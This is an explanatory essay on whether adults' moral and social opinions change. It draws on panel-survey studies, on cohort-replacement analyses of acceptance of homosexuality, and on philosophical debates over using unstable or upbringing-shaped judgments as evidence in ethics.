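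A high φ does not always mean that people changed their standards. The highest φ was for confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, among the group interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews, so a voter who wanted the same things from a president throughout could gain or lose confidence, then give the new answer again in 2012.

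Age made less difference than the impressionable-years hypothesis suggests. Of the 108 items with some sign of updating, only 22 showed a fairly consistent difference between younger and older adults. On most of these, younger adults updated more, as the hypothesis predicts. On whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, for example, the signs of updating disappeared after age 30. But on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not think seriously about some questions until they face the problem themselves.

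### What the test can miss

If every American had become one point more tolerant between two interviews, φ would not have changed, because α absorbs any shift that everyone shares. The test therefore detects lasting changes in people's positions relative to one another, but could miss a moral change shared by the whole country.

Random error also pushes φ towards .5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, and the size of this effect matters a great deal for the question of lifelong stability. Suppose the active updating model is right and every real change lasts. People's true positions start with a variance of 1, new experiences add .1 to it every two years, and random error adds .5 to the variance of each answer, which gives a reliability of about two thirds. The formula then yields a φ of about .57, well within the range that Kiley and Vaisey found for most questions.

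In this example, if positions follow a bell curve, 87 per cent of the people in the upper half would still be there after four years, 80 per cent after ten and 70 per cent after forty. So a φ only slightly above .5 could mean that nobody ever changes for good, or that everyone changes a little all the time and drifts a fair distance over a lifetime. Four years of interviews are too few to distinguish these possibilities reliably.

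Vaisey and Kiley returned to the same data in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). The 2020 formula tests the models only on the third answer, so someone who gives the same answer twice and then a new one does little to distinguish between the models. The 2021 method compares how well each model reproduces the averages and spread of all three answers and the relations among them. If people update, answers two years apart should resemble each other more than answers four years apart, whereas if they have settled dispositions, the gap between interviews should make no difference.

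They analysed the three groups separately, which gave 536 sets of data. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71 per cent of these and the active updating model in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. For 69 questions, the settled dispositions model fitted better in all three groups. The updating model did so for only three: whether people read a newspaper, go to bars, and have a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun normally stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it.

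An even simpler model, in which nobody's baseline moves and the group's average stays the same, fitted 83 per cent of the data sets acceptably. This partly answers the concern about shifts that everyone shares, since such shifts would have moved the averages. The concern about small lasting changes remains, and Vaisey and Kiley accept that such changes may be too rare to detect in samples of this size with imperfect questions. They also accept that neither of their methods can measure what proportion of people change.

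### Following people for longer

The German sociologist Philipp Lersch thought that the choice between the two models was a false one. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023), he proposed a third, the life course adaptation model. It gives each person a starting level $a$ and a yearly rate of change $b$:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + v_t$$

Someone who starts at 3 and rises by .05 a year will be at about 3.5 after ten years, with ups and downs along the way. Early upbringing can have a lasting influence on the starting level, but later life can gradually move a person away from it. Unlike active updating, this model also allows for delayed effects. For example, a girl whose parents divorce may not change her views on marriage until she thinks about getting married.

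Lersch tested the three models on six surveys from Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, with questions covering periods of three to 36 years. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a later paper by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, who were among those he was arguing with, describes the results in detail. Of 428 questions, 297 fitted Lersch's model best, 112 fitted settled dispositions best, and none fitted active updating best. On average, people changed by about .07 standard deviations in ten years.

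At that rate, someone who kept moving in the same direction for fifty years would shift by .35 standard deviations. If she started in the middle of the group and moved up while everyone else stayed put, she would end up above about 64 per cent of them. If rises and falls cancel out in the average, individuals will have moved further than the average indicates.

The two sides' findings were also more similar than their conclusions imply. Lersch detected lasting change on 69 per cent of his questions, while in 2020 Kiley and Vaisey had detected at least some on 59 per cent of theirs. Both sides thought the change was small compared with the differences that already existed between people. Lersch stressed that adults do change, while Kiley and Vaisey stressed that they don't change much.

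Researchers who follow enough people for enough years will find some lasting change on almost any question, even if it is too small to matter. Counting the questions on which people change will not settle the dispute, because the count depends on the size and length of the study.

### How much of the difference between people comes from change

Edelmann and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of the amount of change. Starting from Lersch's model, they divided the variation in answers to each question into three parts:

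- Stable differences are the differences between people's typical positions over the whole study.
- Steady change is what each person's own upward or downward trend adds.
- Fluctuation is everything else, including random error and changes that later reverse.

The measure, ω (omega), leaves fluctuation out:

$$\omega = \frac{\text{steady change}}{\text{steady change} + \text{stable differences}}$$

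In answers to the General Social Survey's question on whether an extramarital affair is wrong, stable differences between people made up .64 of the variation, steady change .14 and fluctuation the remaining .22. ω is the share of the variation, excluding fluctuation, that came from people changing during the study. For this question it is .14 divided by .78, or about 18 per cent.

Across 609 questions in seven surveys, the median ω was .094 and the highest was .26. The table gives the figures for some questions that are plainly about morality.

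| Question | Country | ω |
|---|---|---|
| Lying in one's own interest | Switzerland | .21 |
| Cheating on a tax return | Switzerland | .20 |
| An extramarital affair | United States | .18 |
| Letting an incurably ill patient die | United States | .14 |
| The death penalty | United States | .12 |
| Abortion after rape | United States | .12 |
| Keeping money one has found | Switzerland | .11 |
| Sex before marriage | United States | .07 |
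| Claiming benefits one is not entitled to | Switzerland | .05 |
| Abortion for any reason | United States | .03 |
| Suicide by someone incurably ill | United States | .01 |
| Failing to report damage to a parked car | Switzerland | .00 |

Moral questions as a group do not seem to be more settled than others. On lying and tax evasion, change accounted for about twice the usual share of the variation. But the Swiss questions all concern some form of honesty, and their figures span the table's full range. It is hard to believe that people revise their views on lying but never on leaving the scene after denting someone's car. Half the variation on the parked car question was fluctuation, which could easily have hidden some real change, so the figure for any single question is not very reliable.

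A median of .094 can reflect substantial change, because the measure makes change look small. Suppose people's typical positions have a standard deviation of 1, and during the study half of them rise steadily by a full standard deviation while the other half fall by as much. If researchers question them at the beginning, middle and end, each person is half a standard deviation from her own midpoint at the first interview, exactly on it at the second, and half a standard deviation past it at the third. The average square of those distances is only .17, so ω is .17 divided by 1.17, or about .14, even though everyone has moved a full standard deviation. With the same pattern of change, an ω of .094 would require everyone to move by about .8 standard deviations.

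ω may also be too high, because Edelmann and colleagues fitted each person's trend to the same answers they then used to measure how much it explained. When someone has answered only three times, a trend can partly reflect chance ups and downs. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, addresses this problem by measuring how much accounting for steady change improves predictions of answers researchers have not yet seen. It found little improvement on several questions from a British survey. People may still have changed, because a real trend that is hard to estimate from a few noisy answers won't improve predictions much either.

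Assuming that views change in a straight line is another simplification. Someone who became strongly opposed to the death penalty at thirty and returned to her old view at forty would have changed her mind for ten years, but ω would count most of this as fluctuation. A revised version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* considers how to measure change that does not follow a straight line. It covers 610 questions and still concludes that change explains only a modest share of the lasting differences between adults.

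People would probably show more change if researchers followed them for longer, since ω usually fell when Edelmann and colleagues left out the last round of interviews. ω was also higher for questions with more answer options. A yes-or-no question will not show that a person has moved from "agree" to "strongly agree".

### Graduates

Edelmann and colleagues also compared Americans who had a bachelor's degree at the first interview with those who did not. ω was lower for graduates on more than 80 per cent of the 183 General Social Survey questions. Most of the differences were under two percentage points, though a few exceeded five. When people were asked whether they were liberal or conservative, steady change accounted for almost four times as large a share among non-graduates as among graduates.

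One possible explanation is that university makes people's views more stable. Like the Bennington women, students might change more than other young people and then less for the rest of their lives. People who start work at eighteen might meet the same arguments later and more gradually.

But Edelmann and colleagues did not show that university was the cause. Graduates and non-graduates also differ in age, class and much else, and people with firm views at eighteen may be more likely to go to university. Because ω is a share, it could also be lower among graduates because they disagree with one another more. If both groups changed by the same amount, the group with larger stable differences would have the lower ω.

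### Does adult life change people's views?

Lersch attributes lasting change to people taking on new roles and meeting new people. If he is right, their views should shift after major changes in their lives. Turgut Keskintürk, one of Edelmann's co-authors, pointed out that measuring the total amount of change cannot test this. Adults might change little because their views are settled or because their circumstances are stable.

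*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk 2024) used four long-running surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain to study the effects of marrying, having a first child, losing a spouse through divorce, separation or death, starting work, becoming unemployed and retiring. It compared the change in people's answers after each event with the change over the same period among people who had not been through it. This removes any existing differences between, say, people who marry and people who stay single, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

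None of the six events had a substantive effect on the 40 political measures, which included views on immigration, redistribution, trust and whether men should be the breadwinners. People's age at the time of the event and their interest in politics made no difference.

This result is evidence against the idea that young adults change their views mainly because so much happens to them at once, since starting work and marrying are among the events that were supposed to explain the change. It also casts some doubt on whether parenthood changed the values of the youngest Dutch generation, although Keskintürk did not measure Schwartz values. However, averages can hide opposite effects. Unemployment might persuade one man that the state should do more for the poor and another that he can rely only on himself. The six events also did not include moving to a society with different norms, which might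 change people more than marriage does.

### Settled since when?

Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, showed that a stable baseline in adulthood, often taken as a sign of early upbringing, could arise in a different way. They begin with an urn that contains one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. Each draw makes its own colour more likely in future. After a hundred draws, one urn may be mostly red and another mostly black, and both will keep roughly the same mix from then on. An observer who saw only the sequence of colours could not tell these urns from ones filled with different mixtures at the start.

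Opinions might develop in a similar way. Imagine a woman who has no particular leaning on euthanasia at eighteen. Whenever the subject comes up, she is guided by the average of everything she has thought about it before, plus whatever strikes her that day. If baselines in the settled dispositions model vary as much as passing influences do, and both follow a bell curve around zero, the matching formula for her $n$th answer is:

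$$y_n = \frac{n-1}{n} \times (\text{average of earlier answers}) + \sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}} \times v_n$$

Suppose a woman's second answer to a question starts from half of her first, and her twentieth starts from 95 per cent of the average of the previous nineteen. By then, a single new experience hardly changes her answer. At fifty she will seem to have a fixed disposition, even though she had none at eighteen and her view grew out of chance experiences in her twenties. Gelastopoulos and colleagues proved that this process and the settled dispositions model produce exactly the same pattern of answers, so no statistical test on the answers alone can tell them apart.

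This is implausible as a complete account of moral opinion, because twin and adoption studies suggest that people differ in inherited tendencies and upbringing before they have had time to build such a history. But Gelastopoulos and colleagues also showed that mixtures of the two processes can fit the data equally well. Adults' answers return to a baseline, but that doesn't show how much of the baseline comes from childhood.

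A more basic problem is that the General Social Survey interviews nobody under 18, and Edelmann and colleagues studied only people aged 18 to 79. A woman who first answers at 60 has already been an adult for more than forty years. If her answers at 60, 62 and 64 vary around the same point, she may have reached that point at 8 or at 58. The measure ω treats everything that happened to her before the first interview as part of a stable difference. Many members of the class of 1965 moved away from their parents' views between 18 and 26. If first interviewed at 50, some of them might have looked settled in opinions they had not held at 17.

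Most of the questions are also not about morality. They cover trust in banks, hopes of finding a good job, satisfaction with life and visits to bars, so the overall percentages are weak evidence about moral views. Even the moral questions are mostly about whether one practice, such as abortion or adultery, is acceptable, and a person's answer can change while the value behind it stays the same.

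## Changing opinion on homosexuality: changed minds or new generations

In 1973 about three quarters of American adults said that sex between two adults of the same sex is always wrong, and most children then presumably learned the same. By 2021 only about a quarter of adults did. Either many people gave up a moral judgment they had learned as children, or they kept it until they died and younger people learned something else.

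### Fifty years of answers

The table shows General Social Survey answers reported by the demographics blog Demo Memo (2022). The remaining respondents said "almost always wrong" or "wrong only sometimes".

| Year | Always wrong | Not wrong at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 73% | 11% |
| 1980 | 74% | 14% |
| 1990 | 76% | 13% |
| 2000 | 59% | 29% |
| 2010 | 46% | 43% |
| 2021 | 27% | 61% |

Support for same-sex marriage rose just as steeply, from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016. Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* reports these figures and finds that hardly any other opinion tracked by two long-running American surveys changed as much.

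Acceptance has since declined a little. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for legal same-sex marriage peaked at 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023 and had fallen to 65 per cent by May 2026. The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 64 per cent in 2023. It was still 64 per cent in May 2025 and was 62 per cent in 2026. Most of the decline came from Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2026, while Democrats' support stayed at 87 per cent.

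### Dividing a trend in two

Researchers try to measure how much of a rise in acceptance comes from cohort replacement and how much from people changing their minds. In a hypothetical country with two equally large generations of adults, 10 per cent of the older generation and 20 per cent of the younger accept same-sex relations in 1990, so the average is 15 per cent. By 2020 the older generation has died and an equally large new one has reached adulthood. Acceptance has risen to 50 per cent in the 1990 younger generation and is 70 per cent in the new one, so the average is 60 per cent.

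The survivors make up half the population, and acceptance of homosexuality among them rose by 30 percentage points, which adds 15 points to the average. In the other half, younger people with 70 per cent acceptance replaced older people with 10 per cent, which adds another 30 points. On this count, changed minds explain a third of the 45-point rise.

But the older generation may have changed their minds before they died. If acceptance among them rose by 30 points, as it did among everyone else, the newcomers replaced a group with 40 per cent acceptance rather than 10. Replacement then contributed only 15 points, and changed minds explain two thirds of the same rise.

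A widely used method, which the sociologist Glen Firebaugh described in 1989, makes the second assumption. It estimates how much acceptance rises with each calendar year among people born at the same time, and how much it rises with each later year of birth among people surveyed at the same time:

$$\text{change within generations} = \text{rise per calendar year} \times \text{years elapsed}$$

$$\text{replacement} = \text{rise per year of birth} \times \text{shift in average birth year}$$

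In a 2012 analysis, Dawn Baunach, a sociologist at Georgia State University, attributed only about a third of the rise in support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010 to younger generations replacing older ones. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied Firebaugh's method to the share of people answering "not wrong at all". The table gives its results in percentage points.

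| Period | Total rise | Change within generations | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | about 17 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | about 27 | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | about 47 | 27.2 | 17.4 |

The two parts don't add up exactly to the total because the method fits straight lines to opinions that did not change at a steady rate, but the pattern is clear. Before 1991, each new generation was more accepting than the last, but people became less accepting over time, and the two trends nearly cancelled out. Then people of all generations began to grow more accepting, and after 2002 they did so by about 1.3 points a year.

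The early decline could be an effect of ageing or of events in the 1980s, such as the AIDS epidemic. Firebaugh's method can't separate these explanations, because a person's age is determined by their birth year and the year of the survey. Much of the replacement effect also reflects other differences between generations. When Kranjac and Wagmiller accounted for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, their estimate of the replacement effect for the whole period fell by 46 per cent.

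### The same people, asked again

Surveys that question new people each time can show only that a generation's average has moved. Among baby boomers, support for same-sex marriage rose from 14 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2012, according to Demo Memo (2013). Deaths alone could hardly have tripled support in a generation whose oldest members were then 66.

*Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) provides more direct evidence from a panel of 1,378 American adults who answered the same question in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Respondents could support full marriage rights, only civil unions or domestic partnerships, or no legal recognition. Between one survey and the next, 16 to 29 per cent changed their answer, mostly towards more support. Over the eight years, support for full marriage rights rose by 13 percentage points.

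This panel added no new generations, so generational replacement explains none of its rise in support. In the General Social Survey, which does include new adults, support rose by about 20 points over the same years. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changed minds account for about two thirds of the rise in the General Social Survey, close to Baunach's estimate.

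Older people in the panel changed as much as younger ones. Lee and Mutz found no reliable difference by sex, race, income, education or region either. Republicans changed more than Democrats, who had started out more supportive and had less room to change.

Yet people largely kept their positions relative to one another. In *Change and Continuity in Attitudes Toward Homosexuality Across the Lifespan*, Ekstam analysed the three General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014. The correlation between people's answers four years apart was .72 on whether same-sex relations are wrong and .70 on same-sex marriage. These correlations were higher than those for abortion, marijuana, or whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. Over two years, both correlations were .72, so people's relative positions changed almost no further in the next two.

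People's answers about same-sex relations became more stable with age. The coefficient linking a person's answers four years apart rose from about .63 at age 18 to .82 at 80. Ekstam takes this as support for the view that generational replacement drove the change in public opinion. But the average answer also changed during those four years, and a high coefficient doesn't rule out everyone becoming more accepting together.

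Kiley and Vaisey also found signs on all six of the survey's questions about gay rights that some people's views had changed relative to other people's and stayed changed.

### Judgments that changed as generations died

Opinion on interracial marriage followed a different course. In 1972 over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against it. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey 2023), a set of lecture slides, attributes about 85 per cent of the change to cohort replacement. If that is right, most people who entered adulthood opposed to interracial marriage never accepted it.

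In 2016, Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo also concluded that cultural change most likely comes from younger cohorts replacing older ones. They had compared how much Americans' answers to a wide range of questions varied between survey years and between birth cohorts. Kiley and Vaisey's later panel results mostly agree, especially on moral and social questions. Answers about public spending showed more lasting change, but some of it may only reflect changes in the budget.

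Premarital sex is a closer comparison because it also concerns sexual morality. Downey, in *Sexual morality*, used a statistical model to separate differences between birth years from differences between survey years. The share of Americans who consider premarital sex always or almost always wrong fell from about 47 per cent in 1972 to about 20 per cent in 2024. The share was over 70 per cent among people born in 1900 and is close to 10 per cent among those born in the 2000s. Survey year made a difference of only about eight percentage points. It mattered far more for views on same-sex relations, though birth year still made a large difference in Downey's model.

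Vaisey suggests that gay rights were an exception because they received so much public attention. Kiley and Vaisey add that attention is limited, so only a few opinions can change this fast at once. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, a 2024 study of surveys from several countries, is consistent with Vaisey's suggestion, since people have little occasion to revise a view they never discuss. But race was also widely discussed in 1972, so publicity can't be the whole explanation.

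### Why people changed their minds

Contact with gay people may help explain the difference. Gay people are born into all kinds of families, and many come out to people who already know and like them. Lee and Mutz cite evidence that contact reduces prejudice most when people get to know each other before learning that they belong to different groups. That order is seldom possible with race. The share of Americans who knew someone gay rose from 61 per cent in 1993 to 87 per cent in 2013.

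In the panel, people who gained a gay friend or relative between surveys became over 20 points more likely to support full marriage rights. Lee and Mutz compared people only with their own earlier answers, so lasting traits such as a tolerant upbringing can't explain this. The change in opinion could still have come first, because gay people may come out to friends who have become more accepting. Lee and Mutz allowed for this in a further analysis and still found an effect of contact.

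However, the share of the panel with a gay friend or relative rose only from 64 to 71 per cent. If contact raised support by 20 points among that additional 7 per cent, it would account for about 1.5 points of the 13-point rise in overall support. Contact, declining religiosity and rising education together explained about 30 per cent of the increase, and the study did not identify what caused the rest.

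Some people may have followed political or religious leaders, but Lee and Mutz found no sign of this. Democrats and African Americans did not change their views more than others in response to President Obama's support for same-sex marriage, nor did Catholics in response to Pope Francis's more sympathetic tone. Residents of states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage did not change more than others either. However, *Same-Sex Marriage and Attitudes Toward Sexual Minorities*, a preliminary 2018 paper, found that agreement that gay people should be free to live as they wish rose by 3.6 points after a law recognised same-sex couples. This increase began only once the law was in place, which makes it less likely that growing acceptance had produced both.

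Party leaders seem more likely to have caused the recent reversal among Republicans, since it coincided with a conservative campaign against diversity programmes. But Gallup questions different people each year, and some Republicans who accepted homosexuality may have left the party. Re-interviewing people who called themselves Republicans in 2022 would show whether they changed their minds. Party politics may not explain the trend among the young. *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?* (Cox, Grace and Shields, 2026) reports that young men have become notably less supportive of gay rights, but denies that growing religiosity or conservatism is the reason.

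People may also have changed only what they were willing to tell an interviewer. But Lee and Mutz's respondents answered on a computer, where there is less pressure to please, and their support still rose. Tests of implicit attitudes are another check, because most people would find them hard to fake. People sort words and images as fast as they can, and those who are quicker when "gay" is paired with "bad" than with "good" count as biased. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) analysed 7.1 million tests of implicit and stated attitudes from an American website and found that implicit bias about sexuality fell by 65 per cent between 2007 and 2020.

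The results make it unlikely that politeness explains the whole change, although visitors to such a website are not typical Americans and a quick association is not a moral belief. The follow-up, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, found that bias increased again between 2021 and 2024. On sexuality, transgender people, race and skin tone, stated bias rose by 10 to 108 per cent and implicit bias by 6 to 13 per cent, so some people may have become more willing to admit a bias they already had.

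### An old value and a new case

Someone can also reverse her judgment of homosexuality without changing her values. Suppose a woman learned as a child that people should be treated fairly and that gay sex is wrong. At fifty, she finds out that her nephew is gay and can't marry the man he has lived with for twenty years, and she decides that this is unfair. She still values fairness and has given up only the judgment that conflicted with it.

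Public debate increasingly encouraged people to think this way. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe how the debate moved from religion and morality to civil rights and equality. They cite experiments in which arguments against treating gay rights as a religious issue increased support for same-sex marriage.

If concern for fairness caused much of the change in opinion, support for same-sex marriage should have grown faster than moral approval of gay sex, since people can think something wrong and still think the law should treat people equally. It did grow faster in the panels Ekstam analysed, where the average rose over four years by 15 per cent for same-sex marriage and by 7 per cent for the acceptability of same-sex relations. In 2016, 59 per cent of Americans supported same-sex marriage, while about 48 per cent of those who gave an opinion on the General Social Survey's *homosex* question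 still called gay sex wrong at least sometimes. Those figures total 107 per cent, so at least about 7 per cent must have held both views.

But fairness under the law can't explain why so many people also stopped thinking that gay sex is wrong. They may have concluded that it harms nobody. Americans have not become more permissive about sex in general, since nearly all of them still condemn adultery, as they did fifty years ago. Downey conjectures that objections based on concrete harm last longer than those based on religion or social norms, which resembles Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules. If Downey is right, people remained concerned about harm but stopped believing that homosexuality was harmful.

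The same figures would also fit a change of values. People may have come to care less about purity or religious authority, which would weaken their objections to gay sex but not to adultery, which also breaks a promise and hurts a spouse. Asking people why they changed their minds helps only a little. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* describes a 2013 Pew poll in which about a third of those who had changed their minds on same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone gay. Knowing a gay person could lead someone to apply an old value or to adopt a new one.

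People may have changed their minds about homosexuality by applying a value they already held, or because their values changed. To find out which, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly, starting before their opinions changed, and measure their values, beliefs about harm and moral judgments separately. If people applied an old value, those most concerned about fairness at the start should have changed their minds first, and their scores for purity and authority should have stayed the same. If their values changed, those scores should have fallen, and they should also have become more tolerant of other harmless acts that violate purity, such as the family in Haidt's story eating its dead dog.

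## Whether wavering or inherited judgments can serve as evidence in ethics

Many moral philosophers treat people's moral judgments as evidence about what is right. But a society's judgments can reverse within a lifetime, as American opinion on homosexuality did, so philosophers who rely on them need a way to decide which to trust.

### Judgments as data

The best-known method of this kind is reflective equilibrium, which the American philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One starts with considered moral judgments, such as that slavery is unjust, and looks for general principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, one revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until they all fit together. For example, the principle that one should always save as many lives as possible implies that a surgeon should kill a healthy patient if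 the organs would save five others. Most people find this appalling, so they must reject the principle, restrict it or decide that their reaction was mistaken. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) quotes the philosopher Norman Daniels, whose account of the method also includes the theoretical reasons for accepting a judgment or principle, which can be revised too.

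Rawls's considered judgments exclude those people make when they are upset or frightened, when they stand to gain from the answer, or when they have little confidence in it. In a 1951 paper he also required stability, meaning that competent people should judge similar cases the same way at other times and places.

The method tells people to revise their judgments when they find good reason to, so a judgment can change and still be used as evidence. Changes without a reason are a problem. If a woman approves of an act one week and condemns the same act in the same circumstances the next, the two verdicts can't both be correct, and she may have no way to tell which to trust. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people. A judgment that never changes avoids this problem but may have another. If she is sure of it only because her parents taught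 it to her, different parents could have made her just as sure of the opposite.

### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 adults, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which causing one person's death would save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character in the story should do it. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

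The correlation between the two ratings averaged .66. Participants changed 49 per cent of their ratings, and 14 per cent of the ratings crossed the midpoint, from approval to disapproval or the other way. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so most reversals can't have been small shifts around the midpoint. They also didn't come from a few erratic participants, since just over half of the participants reversed at least one rating and only about a fifth reversed more than one.

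Only 8 per cent of participants reversed their verdict on a case about organ transplants, compared with 20 per cent on the least stable dilemma. Yet the correlation for the transplant case was .61, slightly below average. Both figures make sense if nearly everyone condemned the killing. Few people would then change sides, but small shifts in how strongly they condemned it could still lower the correlation by changing how they ranked relative to one another. The correlation can therefore understate the stability of a judgment that almost everyone shares.

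Some participants might have changed their minds for good reasons, perhaps after thinking about the stories or discussing them. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked everyone back for a third round, and 241 people gave usable answers. About 16 per cent said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, but they accounted for only about 19 per cent of the reversals. Participants who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflection were not consistently more likely to change their verdicts.

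The researchers also expected changes based on reasons to last. But people who had reversed a verdict in the first week had about five times the odds of reversing it in the second. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the published figures imply that only roughly a third of them reversed it again, while about 9 per cent of the others reversed theirs. Most of the new verdicts therefore probably lasted at least another week. That doesn't show that reasons produced them, though, since someone who is simply torn will repeat her latest verdict about half the time.

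One could reply that these dilemmas are unusually hard, since their inventors designed them to set one moral concern against another and few people ever face such a choice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong answer that the correlation of .66 is typical of moral questionnaires. For example, when other researchers gave people the original moral foundations questionnaire twice, the correlations ranged from .68 to .82 in one study and from .46 to .75 in another.

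That comparison doesn't settle the matter. Correlations leave out the judgments that everyone shares, such as that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, which are the ones philosophers trust most. The study also didn't measure how confident participants were, so some of the verdicts that changed might never have met Rawls's standard. Answers to more familiar questions seem steadier. In the General Social Survey, about 11 per cent of American respondents changed their yes-or-no answer about abortion after rape over two years. That is a smaller share than changed sides on the dilemmas within a week, though the comparison is rough because the scales differ.

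Random wavering also makes a judgment weaker evidence, but not worthless. If a woman would condemn an act on eight occasions out of ten, a single answer has a 20 per cent chance of misrepresenting her usual view. Taking the majority of five independent answers would reduce that chance to about 6 per cent. Philosophers do something similar when they return to the same cases for years and compare their verdicts with those of colleagues. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that expertise offers much protection, though, because several irrelevant influences on ordinary people's judgments also affect moral philosophers.

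Averaging can recover only the woman's usual view, which may itself be mistaken. In the settled dispositions model, averaging removes the fluctuations and leaves the baseline. If that baseline comes from her upbringing, a more reliable measurement only shows more clearly what she learned as a child.

### The argument from upbringing

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained a committed egalitarian. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (Cohen, 2000), he asked how he could keep this belief when he knew where it came from. He imagined identical twins raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, neither can persuade the other, because each has already heard her sister's arguments and learned to answer them. Each then realises that if they had been swapped as babies, she would almost certainly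 hold her sister's faith.

Cohen turned the worry into an argument with three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival view if you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival view.
3. Many people can easily come to see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than those of people who disagree.
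4. Therefore, those beliefs are irrational.

The argument applies even if each twin has examined her faith carefully and found reasons for it. Cohen argues that upbringing explains the difference between them, since neither has better evidence or has thought more carefully. Someone who believes that the earth is round might also have thought it flat if her parents had told her so, but her case differs because she has far better evidence than people who do think it flat.

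Cohen was not sure the argument is sound. He found each premise hard to reject, but he noticed that people don't usually regard such convictions as irrational, even when they know where the convictions came from.

The third premise is partly a factual claim, and Cohen thought the statistics on how often children share their parents' beliefs were enough to show that upbringing shapes belief. The evidence is more mixed, since parents' influence on some moral opinions fades early in adulthood and twin studies attribute much of the disagreement among adults to genes. But judgments that come from genes are no more trustworthy than judgments that come from parents. A gene that makes someone fearful has no more bearing on whether the death penalty is just than her mother's opinion does. Cohen's thought experiment is most convincing for lessons that a whole society teaches. For example, if a woman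 from Chicago had grown up in Bhubaneswar instead, she might well believe that widows must not eat fish.

Adults can acquire beliefs by accident too. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard largely because Europe sounded more exciting. At Oxford he learned to distinguish statements that are true by definition, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", from those whose truth depends on more than the meanings of their words. Most philosophers of his generation who went to Harvard rejected this distinction, though they knew the same arguments. The women who became liberal at Bennington could also have worried that their politics depended on where they had studied, even though they had abandoned what their parents taught them.

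Sher (2001), in *But I Could Be Wrong*, applied the worry to moral judgments. He argued that they face a serious challenge because both a different upbringing would have given us different judgments and thoughtful people actually disagree about them. He considered factual beliefs safer because few of them are disputed among thoughtful people who have the same evidence but weigh it differently. For example, members of a society that blames disease on spirits lack evidence that a doctor has, so the doctor need not worry that she would have agreed with them if she had grown up there.

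Some moral disagreements are therefore less troubling than they look. If Turiel's reply to Shweder is right, the dispute over whether widows may eat fish was largely about facts, and a Chicagoan with good reason to doubt that the meal would cause suffering has better grounds for her verdict. But beliefs about harm did not explain the disagreement Haidt's team found over acts such as eating a dead pet, so neither side there can point to a factual mistake.

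### Origins or disagreement

Every belief has causes, and some of them are good reasons, so a belief can't be discredited merely by describing its cause, as people often try to do. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because one remembers that his name is Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief. An upbringing can cause a belief without supporting it, but this alone doesn't show that the belief is false or that the person has no other grounds for it.

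White concluded that Cohen's real problem was that intelligent, well-informed philosophers reject his view, and that how he came to hold it gives him no further reason for doubt. If this is right, tracing moral judgments back to childhood has no special importance for ethics. A philosopher could ignore the research on parents and children and just ask who disagrees with her and how good their judgment is.

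White's view faces a difficulty because a judgment's origins can seem troubling even when nobody disagrees with it. Suppose Harvard had no graduate students, but Cohen knew that any students it admitted would reject his distinction. White accepts that Cohen should still worry, and explains this too by expected disagreement. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, also defends the view that disagreement is the source of the problem. He argues that possible disagreement can matter as much as actual disagreement if it is only an accident that nobody holds the opposing view. If an earthquake killed everyone who rejected a moral judgment, the survivors would not gain a better reason to accept it.

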